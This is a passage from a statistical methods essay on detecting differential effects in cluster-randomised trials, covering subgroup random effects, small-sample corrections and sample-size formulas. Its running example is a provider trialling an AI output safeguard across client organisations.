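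Comparisons of regulated and unregulated organisations do not have this problem, because they have no subgroup random effect to leave out. The only remaining danger is the small number of organisations.

### Simulations with 12 to 100 clusters

*Increased risk of type I errors for detecting heterogeneity of treatment effects* (Hyun, Idu and colleagues, 2026) measures the false-positive rate in cluster-randomised trials, including trials with counts and yes/no outcomes. Hyun and colleagues compared three methods:

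- The standard mixed-effects model has one random intercept per cluster.
- The fuller mixed-effects model gives each cluster a separate random effect for each subgroup and lets these effects be correlated. This is equivalent to a random intercept plus a subgroup random effect.
- Generalised estimating equations (GEE) have no random effects. In the version that Hyun and colleagues used, the method estimates the averages as if all patients were independent, then calculates the standard error from how much the residuals vary between whole clusters.

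For counts and yes/no outcomes, all three methods use logarithms or log odds instead of raw averages. Hyun and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials for each combination in seven scenarios. Each cluster had 100 people, or between 25 and 300 in the unequal version.

| Scenario | Variation between clusters in the simulated data | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate random effects for the two subgroups | 50 or 100 |
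| 2 | As in 1, with variances a tenth as large | 50 or 100 |
| 3 | As in 1 | 12, equal or unequal |
| 4 | One random intercept shared by both subgroups | 50, or 12 unequal |
| 5 | As in 4, with three subgroups | 50, or 12 unequal |
| 6 | As in 1, with variances 1.4 times as large in the control arm | 50, or 12 unequal |
| 7 | As in 4, with a real differential effect, to measure power | 50, or 12 unequal |

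When the subgroups had separate random effects of moderate size, the standard model failed badly for every type of outcome.

| Outcome | Clusters | Standard model | Fuller model | GEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 50 | 21.8% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Continuous | 12 equal | 20.5% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Continuous | 12 unequal | 32.1% | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Count | 50 | 47.2% | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Count | 12 equal | 35.6% | 4.1% | 9.9% |
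| Count | 12 unequal | 44.9% | 3.4% | 12.3% |
| Yes/no | 50 | 18.7% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Yes/no | 12 equal | 13.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Yes/no | 12 unequal | 21.0% | 6.8% | 8.7% |

The formula for the variance of the gap predicts the first figure almost exactly. In the continuous simulations, the random effects had variances of 0.2 and 0.1 and a covariance of 0.13, so ω² was 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.26 = 0.04. Individual variation contributed 2 × 0.64/50 = 0.0256. The true variance was therefore 2.56 times the reported variance, which implies a false-positive rate of about 22%. Doubling the number of clusters to 100 barely changed the rate (20.8%), as the formula also implies.

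In the settings for counts, which produced the 47.2% rate, the gap varied between clusters several times as much as it would from individual chance alone, so the rate does not mean that counts are inherently worse. When Hyun and colleagues used variances a tenth as large, chosen to reflect data from a real trial, the standard model's rates fell to between 5.4% and 9.2% across all outcomes. The risk of a false positive therefore depends on how much the gap varies between clusters, which an analyst seldom knows in advance.

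All the 12-cluster analyses in the table used a small-sample correction, yet the standard model had false-positive rates of 14% to 45%. Such corrections account for the difficulty of estimating a variance from few clusters, but they cannot account for a variance that the model leaves out.

Hyun and colleagues also tested the fuller model on data that broke its assumption of equal variances in the two arms. This could happen if a safeguard evened out differences between organisations, so that the gap between user groups varied more in the control arm. With variances 1.4 times as large in the control arm, the fuller model's false positive rates were between 4.0% and 7.4%. The standard model's rate for count outcomes reached 51.8% with 50 clusters, above the 47.2% that the abstract gives as the maximum.

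When one random intercept per cluster was correct, false positive rates were 4.1% to 5.8% for the standard model, 3.1% to 4.5% for the fuller model and 5.5% to 7.7% for GEE. Results with three subgroups were similar, though both mixed-effects models were slightly more conservative. GEE also lost some precision. With 50 clusters and a continuous outcome, the estimates of δ had a standard deviation of 0.051 under GEE and 0.046 under the mixed-effects models. This is because GEE treated everybody as independent, which lets general differences between clusters affect the comparison when the share of each subgroup varies between clusters.

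### Singular fits and lost power

The fuller model often gives a singular fit, in which the software estimates a random-effect variance as exactly zero. This happened in up to 40% of the simulated trials with small random effects. With 12 unequal clusters and a continuous outcome, it happened in 57% of the trials where the subgroups shared one intercept.

When the fuller model gives a singular fit, an analyst can keep it or switch to the standard model. Hyun and colleagues tested a two-step procedure that always switches, and they recommend considering it when random effects are small. In that case its false positive rates were 4.4% to 6.7%, about as good as the 3.6% to 5.6% from keeping the singular fit. But with 12 unequal clusters and moderate random effects, the two-step procedure had rates of 8.9% for continuous outcomes and 14.4% for yes/no outcomes, against 4.8% and 6.8% for keeping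 the singular fit. A variance estimate of zero from 12 clusters is weak evidence that the true variance is zero, and switching to the standard model then causes false positives, so the procedure is unsuitable for trials with few clusters.

Hyun and colleagues found that, when the standard model was correct, the fuller model and the two-step procedure both detected real differential effects less often than the standard model did. The fuller model's loss of power should be small unless there are very few clusters. In a balanced trial, the fuller model amounts to a t-test on the organisations' gaps. If a test using the true variance would have 80% power, the t-test would have about 78% with 40 organisations and 71% with 12.

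Much of the standard random-intercept model's apparent advantage in power comes from its higher false-positive rate. In Barr's simulations with 16 observations per condition, it detected 92% of real interactions and the fuller model detected 66%. After Barr adjusted for the models' different false-positive rates, the figures were 65% and 62%.

### One interaction, three p-values

Hyun and colleagues took up the problem because of a puzzling result in PROUD, a trial of nurse care management for opioid use disorder in 12 American primary care clinics. The trial assigned one of two clinics in each of six health systems to the programme. One outcome was the number of days on which patients with the disorder used acute care, such as emergency departments and hospital wards. The planned subgroup analyses used a standard random-intercept model. The estimated effects were almost identical across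 subgroups and had very wide confidence intervals, yet the tiny differences between subgroups were statistically significant.

The re-analysis tested whether the programme's effect differed between men and women. The estimates are differences in the logarithm of the rate, so −0.14 means that the factor by which the programme multiplied acute-care days was 0.87 times as large for men as for women.

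| Model | Difference between men and women in the programme's effect | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixed-effects model | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fuller mixed-effects model | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| GEE | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

The standard model's error of 0.04 is implausibly small for a trial with 12 clinics. The same model gave the programme's effect among women a standard error of 0.37. Some of the difference is expected, because general differences between clinics cancel when men are compared with women in the same clinic. But the model also assumed that the gap between men and women was the same in every clinic, apart from chance variation that followed a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Hospital days usually vary far more than that, because a few patients account for many of them. Both assumptions probably made the standard error too small.

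The estimates differ in sign. Clinics had between 12 and 434 patients, and the share of women ranged from 36.5% to 72.4%. GEE gave every patient equal weight, while the mixed-effects models gave patients in small clinics more weight, so the methods averaged over the clinics differently. The estimate of 0.21 is still unreliable, because its standard error of 0.45 is too large for the trial to provide much information about differences between men and women.

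Another way to check the p-value of 0.01 is to count the possible assignments. With two clinics in each of six health systems, there were only 2⁶ = 64. A two-sided test based only on those assignments could not give a p-value below 2/64, or about 0.03, however large the difference. The main analysis planned in the *PRimary Care Opioid Use Disorders treatment (PROUD) trial protocol* included a random effect for each health system to reflect the pairing, but the re-analysis by sex had random effects for clinics only.

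### Inference with few clusters

Even a model with the right random effects produces too many false positives if the analyst treats its estimated variances as exact. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016) simulated tests of the average effect in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*. With six clusters, the false-positive rate was about 8.5% for uncorrected mixed-effects models and 18.5% for uncorrected GEE. With 70 clusters, the rates were still 5.5% to 6%. Every corrected method stayed below 5.2%. In a real trial of blood transfusion with six clusters, methods without a suitable correction gave p-values of 0.01 or less, while suitable methods gave values from 0.04 to 0.15. Kahan and colleagues also reviewed 100 published trials and judged that 65% of the 99 that reported their number of clusters were at risk of too many false positives. No trial that used a mixed-effects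 model or GEE reported a small-sample correction.

The simplest correction replaces the normal distribution with a t distribution, whose wider tails allow for error in the estimated variance. The analyst must choose the degrees of freedom. In *Comparing denominator degrees of freedom approximations for the generalized linear mixed model*, Li and Redden (2015) compared five rules for doing this with yes/no outcomes and 10 to 30 clusters. The between-within rule, which sets the degrees of freedom for the average effect to the number of clusters minus two, kept the false-positive rate at 5% even with 10 clusters. According to Hemming and Taljaard, this rule works best when clusters vary little in size.

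However, the between-within rule can produce false positives when testing subgroups of users. It assigns within-cluster degrees of freedom to any effect that varies inside a cluster, and the product of safeguard and experience varies inside an organisation. In the 40-organisation trial, the rule would give 38 degrees of freedom for the average effect but several thousand for δ. The second figure is right only if the gap between novices and experts does not vary between organisations or teams.

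The Satterthwaite method sets the degrees of freedom to 2[E(V)]²/Var(V), where V is the estimated variance of δ̂, so a less precise variance estimate gives fewer degrees of freedom. The Kenward-Roger method uses the same degrees of freedom for a single coefficient but also enlarges the standard error. Both assume that the model includes the right random effects and that these are normally distributed. Li and Redden found both methods very conservative for yes/no outcomes with fewer than 30 clusters, especially when cluster sizes varied, so they can miss real effects.

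Cluster-robust standard errors need fewer assumptions about how outcomes are correlated within an organisation. The analyst adds up each organisation's residuals, weighted by the covariates, and uses the variation in these totals to estimate the variance of the model's coefficients. This allows any pattern of correlation among colleagues, including a subgroup gap that varies between organisations, provided that organisations are independent of one another. With few organisations, the variance estimate is too small because fitting the model makes the residuals smaller than the true errors. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2016) describes a correction called CR2, which rescales each organisation's residuals so that the variance estimate would be unbiased under a simple "working model", such as independent errors with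 equal variance. If the working model is wrong, some bias remains, but it shrinks as the number of organisations grows.

Pustejovsky and Tipton pair CR2 with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom, which depend on how evenly the effect modifier is spread across clusters. In the 40-organisation trial, the test of δ would have 38 degrees of freedom if novices made up half of every organisation, but far fewer if most of the novices worked in five organisations. The method keeps the false-positive rate at or below its target in nearly all cases when the test has more than four or five degrees of freedom.

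The wild cluster bootstrap avoids the t distribution. The analyst fits a linear regression with δ set to zero, then randomly chooses, with equal probability, whether to keep each organisation's residuals as they are or reverse all their signs. Adding the residuals back to the fitted values creates an artificial data set in which δ is zero but colleagues' outcomes are still correlated. After repeating this 9,999 times, the analyst compares the real t-statistic with the artificial ones. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, recommend almost always using some version of this method. It requires independent clusters that are not too different from one another, and reversing signs makes the artificial errors symmetrical. With 10 clusters there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns, though a version with six possible multipliers instead of two provides many more.

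The *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* summarises the usual advice, which is to apply corrections to mixed-effects models with fewer than 30 to 40 clusters and to GEE with fewer than 40 to 50. MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed safe number for cluster-robust tests, because 20 clusters can be enough in favourable cases and 200 may be too few in unfavourable ones. With 201 clusters, one of which held half the observations, an ordinary cluster-robust test at the 5% level gave false positives almost half the time. A software provider with one enormous client could easily be in this position. When very few clusters receive the treatment, the wild cluster bootstrap has the opposite weakness and hardly ever finds an effect.

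A randomisation test relies on the random assignment itself, so it needs no assumption about normal distributions or random effects. The provider calculates the gap between novices and experts in every organisation, repeats the random assignment many times on a computer, and counts how often the gaps differ between the simulated arms by at least as much as between the real ones. The simulated assignments must follow the same rules as the real one, which in the 40-organisation trial means putting ten regulated and ten unregulated organisations in each arm. There are about 34 billion ways to do this, so a random sample of them is enough.

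The test's hypothesis is that the alert changes no organisation's gap, which is stricter than a δ of zero. If the alert widened some gaps and narrowed others, the average change could be zero even though the hypothesis was false. With arms of equal size, this should rarely cause false positives. Comparing sectors is harder because no organisation has both regulated and unregulated users, so there is no gap within an organisation to test. The provider would first have to subtract an estimate of the alert's average effect from the results of the organisations that received it, which makes the test approximate.

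### How many degrees of freedom did the Bahamas trial have?

*Subgroup analysis in multi level hierarchical cluster randomized trials* reports a class-size result with a t-statistic of −2.41 from ten schools. The p-value depends on the choice of reference distribution, which depends on which units the analyst counts as independent.

| Units that supply the degrees of freedom | Degrees of freedom | p for t = −2.41 |
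|---|---|---|
| Pupils | About 900 | 0.016 |
| Classes | 30 | 0.022 |
| Schools, if all ten had both large and small classes | 8 | 0.043 |
| Schools, if only seven had both | 5 | 0.061 |

The published value of 0.016 is also what a normal distribution gives, which treats the variation between classes and schools as known exactly. Counting classes is more reasonable, but it assumes that the difference between large and small classes is the same in every school, apart from variation between individual classes. The model that Chakraborty and colleagues propose includes a subgroup random effect for each school because this difference may vary between schools. If the analyst keeps this random effect, each school with both kinds of class provides one observation of the difference, and the other schools provide none.

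The trial's design therefore justifies at most eight degrees of freedom, and the p-value of 0.043 is probably still too low. If the standard error came from maximum likelihood, as in the preprint's formulas, it would be about 10% too small with five schools per arm. Correcting it would change the t-statistic to about −2.16 and the p-value to 0.06. The class-size result justifies testing the idea in another trial, but it is too weak to establish that the programme works better in small classes.

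### Choosing the model in advance

Several of these methods are defensible, and an analyst who tries them all can usually find a small p-value. For example, *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) re-analysed the RESTORE trial to test whether the treatment's effect on time spent on mechanical ventilation depended on cluster size. Two model-based tests gave p-values of 0.69 and 0.80. A different type of test gave the strongest sign of dependence, but simulations suggested that it might produce too many false positives with 30 clusters. The provider should therefore settle the following points before seeing any trial outcomes.

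1. List the levels at which the gap between subgroups could vary, and include a subgroup random effect for each. Novices and experts need one for organisations and one for teams, technical and client-facing teams need one for organisations, and sectors need none. Do not let a significance test decide whether to include them, because Hyun and colleagues note that such tests often have too little power.

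2. Choose the main test and write down its maximum degrees of freedom. With 40 organisations in two arms, this is 38 for subgroups of users or teams. For sectors it is 36, because the test compares four groups of organisations. A t-test on the organisations' gaps is the simplest choice for users and teams. For yes/no outcomes in trials with 30 or fewer clusters, *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* recommends an unweighted analysis of cluster averages as one of two good methods for the average effect, and the t-test on gaps applies the same idea to δ.

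3. Decide what to do if the model does not converge or is singular. The infant-learning study *ManyBabies 3* removed the random effects that mattered least to its theory first, and continued until the model converged. In a subgroup test, the random effect for the gap should be the last to go. If the model still fails, use the t-test on gaps, which does not depend on fitting a mixed-effects model.

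4. Specify a randomisation test as a check, including the number of artificial draws. This is especially useful when one client is much larger than the rest. If the two tests disagree, report both.

5. Rehearse the whole analysis on usage logs from before the trial. Assign the 40 organisations to imaginary arms, test for a differential effect, and repeat this 1,000 times. Nobody had the alert then, so every significant result is a false positive, and there should be about 50. A count of 100 or more would show that the method does not suit the provider's own data, while there is still time to change it.

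## Sample size at each level

A test with the right false-positive rate can still miss a real difference if the trial is too small. The provider needs to know how similar colleagues' outcomes are to plan for the average effect, and to plan for a differential effect it also needs to know how evenly novices and experts are spread across teams and organisations. If every organisation has the same mix, the analyst can compare novices with experts who have the same manager and the same kind of client, but if most novices work in one set of organisations and most experts in another, every other difference between those organisations adds noise to the comparison.

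*Design effect in multicenter studies* (2009) illustrates this with ten made-up centres in which a quarter of all subjects belong to one group. When the group's share is close to a quarter in every centre, the design effect is below 1, so clustering improves precision. The design effect rises above 1 when the share varies a lot between centres, and is largest when each centre contains only one group, as in a cluster-randomised trial.

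### Outcome ICCs and covariate ICCs

*Designing three-level cluster randomized trials to assess treatment effect heterogeneity* gives the variance of δ̂ in terms of four correlations. The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Correlation between two users' | Where the two users work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₀ | Outcomes | Same team | 0.10 |
| α₁ | Outcomes | Different teams, same organisation | 0.05 |
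| ρ₀ | Experience (novice or expert) | Same team | 0.30 |
| ρ₁ | Experience (novice or expert) | Different teams, same organisation | 0.15 |

α₀ and α₁ are outcome ICCs, adjusted for the safeguard and the effect modifier. α₁ is the share of the outcome variance due to the organisation random intercepts, and α₀ is the share due to the organisation and team random intercepts combined. ρ₀ and ρ₁ are covariate ICCs. If half of all users are novices, a ρ₀ of 0.30 means that the share of novices has a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points across teams, and a ρ₁ of 0.15 means that it has a standard deviation of about 19 points across organisations.

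The 40-organisation trial has six teams per organisation (nₛ = 6) and 20 users per team (m = 20). Li, Chen and colleagues summarise the outcome correlations in three numbers, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix:

λ₁ = 1 − α₀ = 0.9

λ₂ = 1 + (m − 1)α₀ − mα₁ = 1.9

λ₃ = 1 + (m − 1)α₀ + (nₛ − 1)mα₁ = 7.9

If the total outcome variance is 1, λ₁ is the variance among users in the same team, λ₂/m is the variance of team averages within an organisation, and λ₃/(nₛm) is the variance of organisation averages. All three λs would be 1 if colleagues' outcomes were unrelated. Because these outcomes are related, comparing teammates is slightly more precise than comparing strangers, while comparing whole organisations is much less precise. The design effect for the average effect is λ₃, and *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the same expression.

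The same three formulas with ρ in place of α describe the effect modifier, and give ζ₁ = 0.7, ζ₂ = 3.7 and ζ₃ = 21.7. From these, the analyst can work out how much of the variation in experience lies at each level:

- within teams: s₁ = (m − 1)ζ₁/m = 66.5%
- between teams in the same organisation: s₂ = (nₛ − 1)ζ₂/(nₛm) = 15.4%
- between organisations: s₃ = ζ₃/(nₛm) = 18.1%

When the provider randomises organisations, the formula that Li, Chen and colleagues derive for the design effect D can be rearranged as

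1/D = s₁/λ₁ + s₂/λ₂ + s₃/λ₃

With the numbers above, 1/D is 0.739 + 0.081 + 0.023 = 0.843, so D is 1.19. Nearly 90% of the information about novices and experts comes from comparing people in the same team, and less than 3% comes from comparing organisations.

If organisations are split equally between the arms and users equally between the subgroups, the variance of δ̂ is

Var(δ̂) = 16Dσ²/N

where N is the total number of users and σ² is the outcome variance. The 16 arises because δ̂ combines the averages of four groups, each with a quarter of the users. Unequal subgroups increase the variance. If only 10% of users were experts, it would be about 2.8 times as large, since the formula depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of users in one subgroup.

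### The effect of larger teams

For subgroups of users, D levels off as the number of users per team increases. As teams grow, λ₂ and λ₃ grow with them, so comparisons between teams and between organisations contribute less and less per user. But λ₁ does not depend on the size of the team, and the share of variation within teams rises towards 1 − ρ₀. The design effect therefore approaches

(1 − α₀)/(1 − ρ₀) = 0.9/0.7 = 1.29

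If ρ₀ is smaller than α₀, this limit is below 1, and a large cluster-randomised trial can estimate δ more precisely than a trial of the same number of unrelated people.

When subgroups consist of whole organisations, the effect modifier varies only between organisations, so both covariate ICCs are 1 and D equals λ₃. Because λ₃ grows with m, from 7.9 with 20 users per team to 14.9 with 40, the extra users add almost no precision, as with the average effect.

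For subgroups of teams, ρ₀ is 1 because everyone in a team belongs to the same subgroup. If ρ₁ is 0.15, the design effect is 2.44. In the 40-organisation trial, though, every organisation has three technical and three client-facing teams. Each team therefore shares its type with only two of the other five, which makes ρ₁ −0.2. General differences between organisations then cancel completely, and the design effect falls to λ₂, or 1.9.

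An analyst who ignored the teams and used the simpler two-level formula could overestimate or underestimate D. For user subgroups, with 120 users per organisation, that formula gives a D of 1.26 using the within-team correlations (0.10 and 0.30) and 1.10 using the between-team correlations (0.05 and 0.15).

### The smallest detectable difference

For 80% power, the true δ must be 2.80 standard errors from zero: the significance threshold of 1.96, plus 0.84 so that the estimate exceeds it four times in five. The trial therefore needs

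N ≥ 16Dσ² × (1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

The formula printed in the paper by Li, Chen and colleagues has a minus sign between the two quantiles where there should be a plus. A provider who used it as printed would recruit about a sixth of the users it needed and have 20% power instead of 80%. The mistake seems to be confined to the printed formula. In the first setting of the paper's simulations, adding the quantiles gives the 42 clusters the paper reports, while subtracting them would give about seven.

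The table shows the smallest differences that a trial with the 4,800 users could detect with 80% power, in standard deviations of the outcome. It also shows these differences for designs in which the provider randomises teams within organisations or users within teams.

| Comparison | Randomise organisations | Randomise teams | Randomise users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices and experts | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
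| Technical and client-facing teams (ρ₁ = 0.15) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Regulated and unregulated organisations | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Average effect | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

With exactly three teams of each kind per organisation, the 0.25 falls to 0.22. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the values in the first column are 3.5, 5.1, 9.1 and 4.5 points. The made-up δ of −6 points is 0.30 standard deviations, so the trial would almost certainly detect a difference of that size between novices and experts, but would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting it between sectors.

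Randomising teams removes λ₃ from the formulas, because each organisation then has users in both arms and its general level cancels. Randomising users also removes λ₂, leaving only λ₁. Randomising below the organisation level greatly improves the estimate of the average effect and the comparison of sectors, but it does little for the comparison of novices with experts, which is already made mostly within teams. A provider that mainly wants to know whether novices benefit more would therefore lose little precision by randomising whole organisations, as long as the gap between novices and experts is about the same in every organisation.

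### User-level differences and the average effect

The minimum detectable difference in effect between novices and experts (0.18) is smaller than the minimum detectable average effect (0.23). The average effect has a variance of 4λ₃σ²/N, while the estimated difference, δ̂, has a variance of 16Dσ²/N. Estimating the difference splits the sample into four groups instead of two, which would make the variance four times as large if the design effects were equal. But the average effect depends entirely on comparing organisations, and its design effect, λ₃, is 7.9. Comparing novices with experts in the same organisation cancels most of the variation between organisations, so the design effect for the difference, D, is 1.19. The difference is easier to detect than the average effect whenever D is less than a quarter of λ₃, which is 1.98 here.

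The advantage disappears when the outcome ICCs are small. With α₀ = 0.015 and α₁ = 0.01, λ₃ would be about 2.3 and the average effect would be easier to detect. The advantage also applies only to effects of the same size, and differences between subgroups are often smaller than the average effect. With two equal-sized subgroups, one must benefit three times as much as the other for δ to be as large as the average effect.

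For subgroups of organisations, the smallest detectable difference is always about twice the smallest detectable average effect, because both have the same design effect. Dong, Spybrook and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion for schools in *Power Analyses for Moderator Effects With (Non)Randomly Varying Slopes*. With few organisations, the ratio is slightly higher. The comparison of sectors has 36 degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from 2.80 to 2.88 and the smallest detectable difference from 0.45 to 0.47.

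The provider also needs to record outcomes separately for novices and experts. *Design and Analytic Methods to Evaluate Multilevel Interventions to Reduce Health Disparities* (2024) describes work on a trial of COVID-19 booster vaccination in care homes, where there was enough power to detect differential effects only when both the effect modifier and the outcome were recorded for individuals. With only a single acceptance rate for each organisation, the provider could not compare novices and experts within teams.

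### How well the formula predicts power

Li, Chen and colleagues checked their formula for user-level effect modifiers by simulating 5,000 trials in each of 24 settings. They varied the number of users per team (20 or 50), the number of teams per organisation (four or eight), the outcome ICCs and the covariate ICCs. They calculated that at least 80% power would require between 10 and 58 organisations, depending on the setting. The simulated power was within one percentage point of the predicted power in every setting, and the false-positive rate was between 4.5% and 5.8%.

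They also calculated sample sizes with an earlier formula that omits covariate ICCs, and it always recommended fewer organisations. In one setting it recommended 18 when 30 were needed, which would have given 59% power. The shortfall was greatest when the covariate ICCs were high.

The same pattern appears in their calculations for a literacy trial in Kenya, which randomised groups of about four schools with 25 children in each. Testing whether the programme's effect depended on children's initial spelling scores would have required 24 groups. Power stayed above 80% across a wide range of outcome ICCs, but a high correlation between the initial scores of children in the same school could reduce it below 70%.

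These simulations confirm the algebra but do not test its main assumption, that the gap between novices and experts is the same in every organisation, apart from chance and the effect of the safeguard. The simulated data came from the same model as the formula, with random intercepts for organisations and teams but no random effect for subgroup. Li, Chen and colleagues list random variation in the effects of covariates, which would include variation in this gap, as a problem for future work.

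### Unequal gaps and the floor

Suppose that the gap between novices and experts does vary between organisations, with a variance of ω². The variance of δ̂ then rises by

4ω²/n꜀

where n꜀ is the total number of organisations, half of them in each arm.

An ω² of 0.05 is not extreme and means that the gap has a standard deviation of 0.22, or 4.5 percentage points in the example. If the average gap without the alert is 12 points, about two-thirds of organisations would have a gap between 7.5 and 16.5 points. With 40 organisations, this variation adds 4 × 0.05/40 = 0.005 to a variance of 0.004. The smallest detectable difference rises from 0.18 to about 0.27, which is larger than the smallest detectable average effect. For the comparison between technical and client-facing teams, the same variation in the gap would raise the smallest detectable difference from 0.25 to 0.32.

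The added variance does not depend on the number of users, so it sets a floor.

| Users per team | Novices and experts, equal gaps | Novices and experts, ω² = 0.05 | Regulated and unregulated organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

If the gaps are equal across organisations, the provider can detect any difference by adding enough users. If they vary, a trial with 40 organisations cannot reliably detect a difference much below 0.20, even with millions of users. Doubling to 80 organisations, with 20 users per team, would reduce the smallest detectable difference to 0.19. To detect a difference of 0.10, the provider would need at least 157 organisations with unlimited users, or about 280 with 20 users per team.

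Dong and colleagues show a similar loss in an example trial with 40 schools and 100 pupils in each. When the gap between two kinds of pupil is the same in every school, the smallest difference the trial can detect is 0.11 standard deviations. When the gap varies between schools with a variance of 0.069, the smallest detectable difference rises to 0.26, and the power to detect a difference of 0.20 falls from almost 100% to 56%. Doubling the number of schools raises the power to 86%. With 40 schools, even an unlimited number of pupils would reduce the smallest detectable difference only to about 0.24. Dong and colleagues recommend planning for a varying gap unless there is strong theory or prior evidence that it is constant.

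The smallest detectable difference, like the false positive rate, depends on whether the gap varies between organisations or between teams. If the variance of 0.05 were between teams instead of organisations, the added variance would be a sixth as large, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.19. The model of Chakraborty and colleagues includes team-level variation for subgroups of users, so a provider that planned a trial with it could recruit too few organisations if the gap actually varied between organisations.

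The provider can lower the floor without recruiting more organisations if it can predict their gaps. For example, it can measure each organisation's gap before the trial and adjust for it in the analysis. If this explained half of ω², the floor would fall from 0.20 to 0.14. Adjusting for an organisation's general level of carefulness would not help, since that already cancels out of the gap. Randomising users within organisations would also lower the floor, because an organisation's usual gap would then be the same in both arms. But this is impossible for safeguards that apply to a whole workplace, and it risks spillover between the arms.

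Leaving out the subgroup random effect raises a trial's calculated power, but it also inflates the test's false-positive rate, as Hyun and colleagues found.

### When every organisation has the same mix

Some trials can avoid estimating the outcome ICC. Yang, Diniz and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Correlation Coefficient Ignorable Clustered Randomized Trials for Detecting Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, prove that it drops out of the variance of δ̂ if every cluster has the same share of each subgroup. The shares need not be 50%, and the result is exact even with few clusters. In a trial with only two levels, the variance becomes

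Var(δ̂) = σₑ² / [N × p(1 − p) × w(1 − w)]

where σₑ² is the variance between individuals in the same cluster, p is the share of users in one subgroup and w is the share of users in the safeguard arm. In the 40-organisation trial, the same cancellation would happen at both higher levels if every team had ten novices and ten experts. The design effect would be 0.9, and the smallest detectable difference would be 0.15 instead of 0.18.

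A provider can choose whose work to examine, even though it usually has no say in who its clients employ. If people have to check AI outputs by hand to measure the outcome, the provider could sample the same number of novices and experts from every team that has enough of both.

Yang and colleagues suggest that such trials can reach any desired power by adding users, which would be useful when no more clusters are available. However, their model has only a random intercept for each cluster, so it also assumes that the gap is the same in every cluster. Fixing the mix of users removes the effect of general differences between organisations but not differences in the gap itself, so a trial with an ω² of 0.05 would still have a floor of 0.20.

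### Organisations of different sizes

Li, Chen and colleagues assume in their formulas that all organisations are the same size, but real client organisations vary. A correction by Tong and colleagues for two-level trials, which Yang and colleagues reproduce, suggests that this variation matters little for subgroups of users but more for subgroups of organisations. Suppose half of the 40 organisations have 40 users and half have 200, so the average is still 120. With an outcome ICC of 0.05 and a covariate ICC of 0.15, the variance of δ̂ for novices and experts rises by about 0.1%. For regulated and unregulated organisations, it rises by about 8.5%.

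The first figure again assumes that the gap is the same in every organisation. If the gap varies between organisations with a variance of 0.05, and half of every team are novices, the same inequality in size raises the variance of δ̂ by about 14% in a mixed-effects model, which gives larger organisations more weight. The increase is about 30% in a simple t-test on the organisations' gaps, because the t-test gives the noisy gaps from small organisations the same weight as the others. The t-test is still a good check on the false-positive rate, but a provider whose clients differ greatly in size should allow for its lower power.

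*Planning a cluster randomized trial with unequal cluster sizes* (Guittet, Ravaud and Giraudeau, 2006) uses simulations to show that very unequal cluster sizes can greatly reduce power to detect the average effect, particularly when there are few clusters or the ICC is high. Both conditions are plausible in a software trial with a few very large clients.

Randomisation can also put most of the users in one arm. In the formula of Yang and colleagues, w(1 − w) is largest when each arm has half the users. If one client had half of all users and the rest were split evenly between the arms, that client's arm would have 75% of the total and the variance of δ̂ would rise by a third. When several clients are large, the provider can avoid most of this increase by randomising large and small organisations separately, but no method of assignment can balance the arms when a single client is enormous.

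Stratifying by sector, as the provider in the example does, has a similar benefit. If simple randomisation had put 13 regulated and seven unregulated organisations in the safeguard arm, the variance of the difference between sectors would have been 10% higher. Avoiding that imbalance improves precision modestly, about as much as adding four organisations. Stratifying by both sector and size would still leave about ten organisations per stratum if the two were unrelated, but with many more characteristics some strata would contain only one or two.

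Missing outcomes also reduce precision. *Accounting for expected attrition in the planning of cluster randomized trials* (2023) gives a sample-size formula for differential effects when outcomes are missing completely at random, and finds that it matters little whether the missing users are concentrated in certain clusters. If a fifth of users in every team had no usable outcome, the smallest detectable difference between novices and experts would rise from 0.18 to 0.20 with equal gaps. The precision of the comparison between sectors would hardly change. But if the novices who stop using the tool are those who struggle with it, the estimate of δ may be biased, and a larger sample will not correct that.

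### Yes/no outcomes

All these formulas are for continuous outcomes. Li, Chen and colleagues say their formulas are at best an approximation for yes/no outcomes, whose variance depends on how common the outcome is. Yang and colleagues note that a formula based on a logistic mixed-effects model exists for two-level trials with equal-sized clusters. For three levels, the provider can use the continuous-outcome formula as a first guess and then simulate the planned analysis.

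A yes/no outcome usually gives less information about each user. In the example, the outcome is a percentage with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the provider instead recorded only whether each user accepted a single test output, and the four groups had the same averages (30%, 20%, 18% and 14%), the standard deviation would be about 40 points. With equal gaps, the smallest detectable difference between novices and experts would double from 3.5 to 7 points, and the trial would be too small to detect a δ of −6 reliably.

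Rare harms are much harder to study. Suppose that 1% of users would cause a serious incident during the trial without the safeguard, and that the safeguard prevents every incident among novices but none among experts. Although this is the largest possible difference in protection, the provider would need about 9,300 users to detect it with 80% power, even if users' outcomes were independent. If the safeguard prevented half of the novices' incidents, the provider would need about 44,000 users. Clustering would increase both numbers.

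### Where the planning values come from

The provider can calculate the covariate ICCs exactly before the trial because it has already fixed the list of users and their subgroups, but it has to estimate the outcome ICCs and ω².

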